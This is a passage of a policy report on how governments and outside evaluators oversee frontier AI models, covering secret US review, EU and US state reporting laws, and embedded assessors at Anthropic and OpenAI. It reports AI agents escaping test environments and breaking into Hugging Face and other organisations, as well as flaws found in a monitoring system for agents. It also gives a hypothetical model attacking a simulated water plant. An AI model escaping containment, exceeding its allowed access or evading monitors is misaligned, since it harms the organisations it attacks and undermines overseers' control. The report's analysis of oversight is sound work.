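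Neither argument applies to the procedure. Protect Democracy accepts this distinction and hasn't asked for the benchmark or the threshold. It is suing for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the process for granting access.

### Companies outside the room

A company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join without knowing how long the government keeps its model or who may use it. Semafor reported industry concern that such companies might decline to join for this reason. They could ask the government whether their model is covered, but might then have to hand over information before learning the terms.

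The administration could answer that most of these companies don't build models powerful enough to need review. That is probably true today, but a company near the threshold can't easily tell whether its models need review. One of Axios's sources summarised the definition as the government telling developers that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

Secrecy can hurt smaller companies even if the government never reviews their products. According to Fortune, some people who work with open models fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones. That label would be a form of risk-washing, since the review covers only hacking and open models are ineligible for it. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) describes the secrecy as an advantage for the large companies that have read the rules. The advantage would be modest if the framework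 contained nothing surprising, but competitors can't check whether it does.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside expert can catch it. For example, a model might score as harmless because the test allowed too little time for each task. The developer might suspect an error, but it may not see the assessment and would have little reason to complain about a result that spared it a review.

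The other agencies offer some protection, since the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark and the director has to consult several officials. But none of them is independent of the government, and the director can overrule them.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' assessments would be a good check on technical mistakes and would not require the government to publish any test questions. They would be a weaker check on political pressure, because many of the centres depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA.

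The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners by what they do. For instance, if a published rule gave priority to power grid operators, an electricity company could see whether it qualified and challenge a refusal. Publishing such a rule seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### Voluntary review and licensing in practice

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Developers may release a model without submitting it for review, so the framework is not formally a licensing regime. The Business Software Alliance, which represents major software and AI companies, welcomed the order in June because it was voluntary, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

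But the ban on licensing covers only powers from that section of the order. The Commerce Department's export controls rest on a separate authority, and the department used them against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer deciding whether to submit its next model has to consider that the same government could restrict its sales. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

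Thierer's description fits the events of June and early July fairly well. Two leading developers changed how they released a model because of the government, and OpenAI waited for approval before a broad launch. Whether the framework has worked this way since August is less certain. OpenAI submitted Astra and released it. There is no public case of a developer facing consequences for refusing a review, or of the agencies blocking a release under the framework, though such a case might not have become public.

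### What the public can check

A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump in a September 9 letter to publish the framework. The 28 signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and procedures. They also argued that Congress needs the framework because it is considering laws on the same subject.

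Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This demand is narrower than publishing test results and harder to refuse, because disclosing the legal authority for choosing trusted partners wouldn't help anyone break into a computer. The government identified a record on this point, a draft executive order from May, but withheld it as confidential legal advice and internal deliberation.

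Protect Democracy also argues that publishing a list of the dangers the review covers would have helped other developers without revealing how any model performed. After Hugging Face was attacked, OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed accounts of how the models had escaped. Other developers could use these accounts to improve their own tests, but they couldn't tell whether the government was checking for the same failure.

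### Mandatory testing and the advantage of size

Congress could replace the voluntary scheme with a legal duty to test. OpenAI has supported something like this for years. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. His comments on the Astra review were more cautious and did not amount to a call for a law. He said that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

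When a market leader asks for regulation, rivals tend to suspect that it wants rules they can't afford. Suppose a review costs $2 million in staff time and secure equipment. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $20 million. A 30-day delay is also more dangerous for a company with one product than for one with dozens. The coalition letter makes a related complaint, that sharing the present framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

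A high threshold would address much of this objection, because a company that earns $20 million is unlikely to train a model near the frontier. A legal duty might even be fairer to small companies than the present arrangement. American agencies generally have to publish binding rules, so a newcomer could read the same rules as OpenAI and plan for the cost. It could also challenge a decision in court more easily than an informal request from the White House.

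Open models would be the hardest case. A developer that keeps its weights private can start with trusted partners and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but published weights cannot be recalled. The government therefore has more reason to test open models before release, yet its framework leaves them out. A requirement that covered them would put a new burden on American open-source developers, many of them small, and would be difficult to enforce against the Chinese companies behind some of the strongest open models.

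## Confidential reports required by law in Europe and US states

The White House's review of frontier models is voluntary, but the EU and California already require developers to report on their most capable models. New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. These laws rely mainly on the developers' own tests, and they differ in how soon officials read the results and how much the public sees.

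Halden, an invented American company with annual revenue of $4 billion, plans to release a model in Europe and the United States on March 2, 2027. On February 16, its testers remove the model's safeguards and test it on a simulated water-treatment plant. Working alone, the model takes control of the plant in 6 of 20 attempts; its predecessor never did. This example assumes that the model is large enough for all these laws to apply and that Halden has signed the EU's code of practice.

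### What goes into an EU model report

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models so capable that a failure or misuse could do widespread damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

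The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the drafters said they expected the chapter to concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

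Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the code's own terms, signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the think tank CSET overstates its effect when it writes that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity". Signing gives a company a clearer way to show compliance and probably some goodwill, but the AI Office can still find it in breach.

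Signatories send the AI Office a model report on each new model. Halden's would have to include:

- why it considers the risks acceptable, and what could make that judgement wrong
- all test results that bear on the risks, with the methods and scoring
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow
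- in outline, the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months

The random samples let officials judge some answers directly, but a sample of five can easily be unrepresentative. If Halden sampled 5 of its 20 attempts on the water plant, the sample would have a 13% chance of including none of the six successful attacks (14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18 × 11/17 × 10/16). To address this, the code also requires any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

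The outline of future techniques is the most commercially sensitive part of the report. The report must also describe discoveries that change the risks, such as a much more efficient model design. A competitor would learn more from this material than from the test scores.

### When the AI Office finds out, and what the public gets

Halden doesn't have to tell the AI Office anything on February 16. Under the code, it first decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself and a margin for error. If the risk is too high, Halden must add safeguards and reassess the model before releasing it. If Halden decides to go ahead, it must submit the model report by the release on March 2.

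The report can also be up to 15 business days late, here March 23, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. Officials might first read about the water plant on launch day and see the transcripts three weeks later. They could learn about it sooner, because the European Commission says the office has held technical talks with developers since 2025, but no rule requires Halden to wait for an answer before launching.

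Halden must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the report unless national security law requires redactions. That exception could matter for an American company, because if a US agency had classified part of Halden's results, the office's copy might lack the most worrying findings. Article 78 of the Act requires the office to keep any trade secrets in the report confidential.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its defences. Halden might say publicly that the model is better than its predecessor at attacking industrial systems, without mentioning water or the success rate.

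A journalist could ask the Commission for the full report under the EU's public-records law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission can withhold it to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model before release. A company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Halden's new result rules out the first exception for cyberattacks. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. A new outside evaluation of that length starting on February 17 would end on March 16, two weeks after the planned launch.

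After release, Halden must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The public could therefore learn about the water-plant problem from an evaluator, if one thought to test for it.

### The AI Office's first use of its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw or recall the model, and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Halden's maximum fine would be about $120 million. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code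 of Practice*).

The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to the same maximum.

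The first serious cases concern the attacks of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Both companies told the Commission privately before telling the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

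*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

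The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to the French news report *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (KultureGeek). On December 4, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission has not fined either company.

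It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the escapes. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian news report, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

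The wording of the exemption supports the lawyers, at least for a model that no customer has used. The official's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. The code expressly covers development before release, and both companies signed it, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the Commission opens proceedings, a court may eventually have to decide.

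The EU AI Office's capacity is also in doubt. The Commission has added 38 staff for enforcement, according to the Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, the German trade site etailment reported in *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these environments are ready, it will depend heavily on what the companies send.

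The AI Office's one other source of information is insiders. Engineers, contractors and others can report a developer and answer follow-up questions through an anonymous online inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). If Halden left the water-plant test out of its report, one of its testers could tell the AI Office.

### California's public reports and confidential summaries

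California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Unlike the EU's code, it makes the main pre-release report public. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the longer "system card" many companies already publish, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

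SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from particular kinds of behaviour, which include autonomous cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Halden's model attacked the simulated plant on its own, so the finding probably belongs in the transparency report. If the model had only coached a human hacker, SB 53 might not have covered the finding, although the EU's code would have.

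The confidential part of SB 53 concerns models that a company uses in-house. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. If Halden's engineers were already using the new model and the next summary was due on March 31, the state office would learn of the risk 43 days after the test. It would receive Halden's own summary but, unlike the AI Office, would have no right to the test results and transcripts.

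Even so, this duty covers internal use, which other regulators can easily miss. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it, and an EU model report is due only when the model goes on the market.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Halden's result is not an incident, because the plant was simulated and nobody was hurt.

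SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments, as whole categories, from California's public-records law, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. This is simpler for a developer than the federal exemption for trade secrets, where an agency has to show that particular information is confidential. It also gives companies an assurance that Doctronic lacked for its monthly reports in Utah. But a reporter can't obtain even a harmless or long-outdated filing. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and combined information.

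SB 53 protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Halden's testers would qualify, but an accountant who came across their results in an email might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

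SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.025% of Halden's annual revenue, while the EU's Act allows fines of up to 3%. Halden would probably worry less about a California fine than about the publicity of being caught.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires the same kind of safety framework and transparency report as California's SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Halden could probably publish one document for both states.

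New York differs most from California in how quickly developers must report incidents. Its deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules, so it could later ask for more detail than California does. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the office's costs, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

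New York's final RAISE Act is milder than the original bill. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original would have required developers to give their safety protocols to the authorities before a release, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is now $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

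Illinois adds a check on whether the reports are true. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to Halden's records could compare the published summary with the original test. But the audit would come at least ten months after the launch, so it would mainly serve as a deterrent.

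Federal law had not displaced any of the three state laws by late 2026. In November 2026, The Paypers reported that California's law was in force and that New York's registration for developers was open. The White House issued an executive order in late 2025 that aimed to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, but such an order doesn't repeal a state law.

California and New York can both accept federal rules as a substitute for their own incident reporting. In New York, the new office would be responsible for approving the federal standard, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The federal review framework of August 2026 reportedly has no process for public incident reports, so it doesn't look like an obvious substitute.

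### If the model attacks a real plant

The deadlines would be different if Halden's model had escaped its test on February 16 and broken into a real water company's computers. The table compares the deadlines in that case with those for the original finding, assuming Halden realised at once what had happened.

| Law | Finding in a simulation | Break-in at a real company | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
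| EU code | Model report by March 2, or an interim report and the full one by March 23 | Report by February 21, or by February 18 if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts the water supply | A high-level summary of the model report, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| California | Published summary by March 2, and possibly a confidential summary by March 31 | Report by March 3, if it counts as a critical safety incident | The transparency report, with redactions, and anonymised yearly information on incidents |
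| New York | Published summary by March 2 | Report by February 19, if it counts as a critical safety incident | The transparency report, with redactions, and yearly reports on AI safety from 2028 |

California's 15-day reporting deadline would fall the day after the launch, so Halden could release the model before telling the state that the model had hacked a water company. New York would receive the report 11 days before the launch, but it has no power to approve or refuse the release.

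However, the break-in might not count as an incident in either state. The definitions cover stolen model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. According to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, they also cover a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt and the damage was small, only the deception clause could apply, and Halden could argue that the model had simply found an open connection.

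The same question arises over the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries. The EU's code is clearer because it lists cyberattacks and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. In Europe, Halden would more likely dispute whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested.

### Who decides what is secret

Developers want to redact public reports to keep attack methods from criminals and training methods from rivals. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

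The objection is that companies decide for themselves what to redact. No official has to approve a redaction before Halden publishes its report, and a company can mistake a merely embarrassing finding for a security risk. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others make a related complaint. They argue that the most demanding duties in the EU rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about matters such as test results.

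The critics' case about redaction is stronger in California than in Europe. The AI Office receives the full model report, so an official can compare it with the public summary and see what the company left out. California's emergency office doesn't routinely receive an unredacted transparency report. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions as far as security allows, and to keep the original for five years. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Halden could leave out the method of attack but couldn't write that the model had shown no dangerous hacking ability.

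These rules help only if someone has a reason to ask for the unredacted report. California could easily improve them by having developers send that report to the emergency office, under the public-records exemption that already covers the other filings. If companies feared a leak, officials could instead read the report at the companies' offices.

Security also justifies fewer redactions than companies may claim. Like Britain's AISI, Halden could publish the score of 6 successes in 20 attempts and keep the transcripts private. Water companies would know from that figure to check their defences, but it would give criminals little help in getting past them.

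### What the filings show so far

In Europe, the public evidence comes mostly from enforcement. The request to more than 30 companies suggests that many developers had neglected even a simple duty to publish, though that duty concerned training-data summaries, and most of the companies probably don't build models with systemic risk. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases show that developers will tell officials about serious failures before they become public. But what companies volunteer may not be enough, since the AI Office had to ask for more information and received its latest replies almost four months after the attacks became public.

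Neither case shows whether a model report had described the danger beforehand. If OpenAI's report said the model could escape its test environment, the office might have been able to act earlier. If the report left this out, the company's risk assessment was probably poor. The Commission can check the report, which outsiders can't read.

California's filings are even less visible. The law has been in force for 11 months, and its exemption keeps each incident report and internal-use summary from the public. The first annual report, due in 2027, may roughly show how many incidents developers have reported. The state has so few large developers that the emergency office will have to keep the report vague to protect their identities. As with pilots' reports to NASA, the number of reports won't show how common incidents are, and the narrow definition of an incident may keep the number low.

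## Outside testers between companies and governments

A private group with no legal powers can see more of an unreleased model than the state that regulates its developer. California's emergency office learns about a developer's internal models from summaries the developer writes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has six people working inside Anthropic, with company laptops and many of the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff.

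Part of the explanation is that METR can't fine Anthropic or delay a launch, so the company risks less by showing it a bad result. The two sides can also agree on their own confidentiality terms, such as which files are off limits and whether a tester may take a laptop home. Public-records laws generally don't cover a private group's files. The drawback is that the company chooses its tester, sets much of the contract and can end the arrangement.

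### Singapore's pairs of companies and testers

Singapore's government has used outside testers to learn how to test ordinary business software. In February 2025 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to promote AI testing, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI, from ten industries including finance and healthcare.

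The pairs tested finished applications rather than the underlying models, because a model that does well on general tests can still fail at a particular job. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records. A public benchmark may show that the model answers medical questions well, but the hospital needs to know how often its summaries leave out an allergy. To measure that, the tester would need records that mention allergies in places where they are easy to miss, an agreed definition of a serious omission, and a doctor to check the scoring.

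The pilot's report, published in May 2025, contains case studies and four general lessons. Testers should focus on the risks of the particular use. They should expect to create test data, because suitable data rarely exists. They should check an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Language models can help score the answers, but people have to design the scoring carefully and check it. Philips ran into this scoring problem in Britain's AI Airlock.

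The government mainly learned about methods, which IMDA drew on for a starter kit on testing applications built with language models. The pilot can't show how often such applications fail in Singapore, because the participants volunteered.

In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation followed it with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which extended the scope to AI agents and risks such as data leaks. Its main attraction is help with testing rather than relief from rules. Specialist firms do the testing, which a regulator would supervise in a sandbox like the FCA's. A company can therefore get a difficult product tested without handing the evidence to an enforcement agency.

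### Bargaining over the right to publish

Testing a frontier developer is harder to arrange because the assessor may need to know how the company trained its model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, but industry contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

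After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the two leading developers promised outside evaluators more independence and access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would give them employee-like access. Later that month Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes a commitment to independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

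The companies offered less in private negotiations than they had promised. As recently as October 5, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

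### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. It is creating three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

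OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments at length:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.
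- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The most detailed public terms are METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
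| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Four claims about covert misbehaviour by models |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Agreed models, code, training data and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
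| Staff | Can share information with METR as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Pre-approved employees, and others once Apollo has involved OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

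OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay can protect users while engineers fix a flaw, but a long one could keep a finding from the public until after a launch.

The difference in scope probably matters more than the difference in redaction. METR can publish its view of Anthropic's practices, including whether the company keeps its own safety promises. As thezvi points out, none of the four OpenAI assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its promises. METR had asked to examine internal incidents at OpenAI, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. A second, broader METR assessment would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but it depends on further agreement.

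Access to staff also differs. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone, but it can look for independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over claims that only its own records could prove.

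If OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer in advance, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would therefore know who wanted to talk before Apollo heard what they had to say. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where employees talk to each other. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

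On this evidence, OpenAI hasn't yet delivered the employee-like access that Altman promised. Anthropic has come closer, although METR can't see everything an employee can.

### Who pays, and what reaches a government

An evaluator that needs a developer's money has a reason to go easy on that developer. Anthropic's conditions bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can afford this independence because, by its own account, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI has previously paid outside testers in money or subsidised computing, regardless of their findings, according to Stan Ventures. Press accounts of the November agreements don't include a price.

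Goodfire's position is the most awkward of the four. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal suggests independence, but Goodfire helps OpenAI debug its models, which makes it closer to a contractor than to an auditor.

Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that offends one developer may lose its best source of evidence and worry other developers too.

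Governments can read whatever the assessors publish. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. But press accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI terms mention no right for an assessor to send a government the redacted passages. Under the EU code, a confidentiality agreement can keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office.

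A clause permitting a confidential copy for a named agency would fill this gap, but it would also give companies one less reason to admit outside testers. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer facing such a lawsuit would hesitate to commission a frank report that went directly to the state. An AI agency could reduce this reluctance by accepting assessors' reports under the same ban on punishment that protects American pilots.

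### What the assessors have published

METR has published more than any other embedded assessor, and it has worked under widely varying terms. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR judged the report's redactions justified on balance, which gave readers an outside opinion on the material they couldn't see.

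In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. Anthropic's report contained no redactions that the company wanted METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence that was not public, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

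METR used another method for a joint assessment of four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The exercise covers companies rather than individual models, so METR can repeat it without waiting for a launch, which suits models that a company uses only in-house.

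OpenAI's first trial of an embedded evaluation, from July 21 to August 11, 2026, was more restrictive. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators found serious flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed in its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

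A separate investigation, into the attack on Hugging Face, shows why an evaluator needs time as well as permission. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from the incomplete set.

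OpenAI redacted non-public information from that report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, Reuters reported. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents. A company can therefore soften a report even without a veto. The evaluators deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, because readers could not otherwise have known about it.

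METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on October 20 and November 5. Anthropic finished that report before it announced METR's new access, so the reviews are at best a partial test of the arrangement. OpenAI announced Apollo's four-month assessment in mid-November, so final results are unlikely before March 2027.

Confidential information can also leak from outside testers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's team embedded at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This separation is a version of the clean team, and should reduce what a break-in at METR's own offices would expose.

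### How far the bank comparison goes

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident examiners, the officials that regulators station inside the largest banks. Both arrangements address the same problem, which is that banks and AI developers know their own risks better than any outsider does. Someone who is there every day can also notice things that a yearly visitor would miss. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic.

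The largest difference is legal power. American bank examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR has none of these powers. Anthropic excludes model architecture from METR's routine access, whereas a bank can't withhold its riskiest loans from examiners or end an examination because it dislikes their conclusions.

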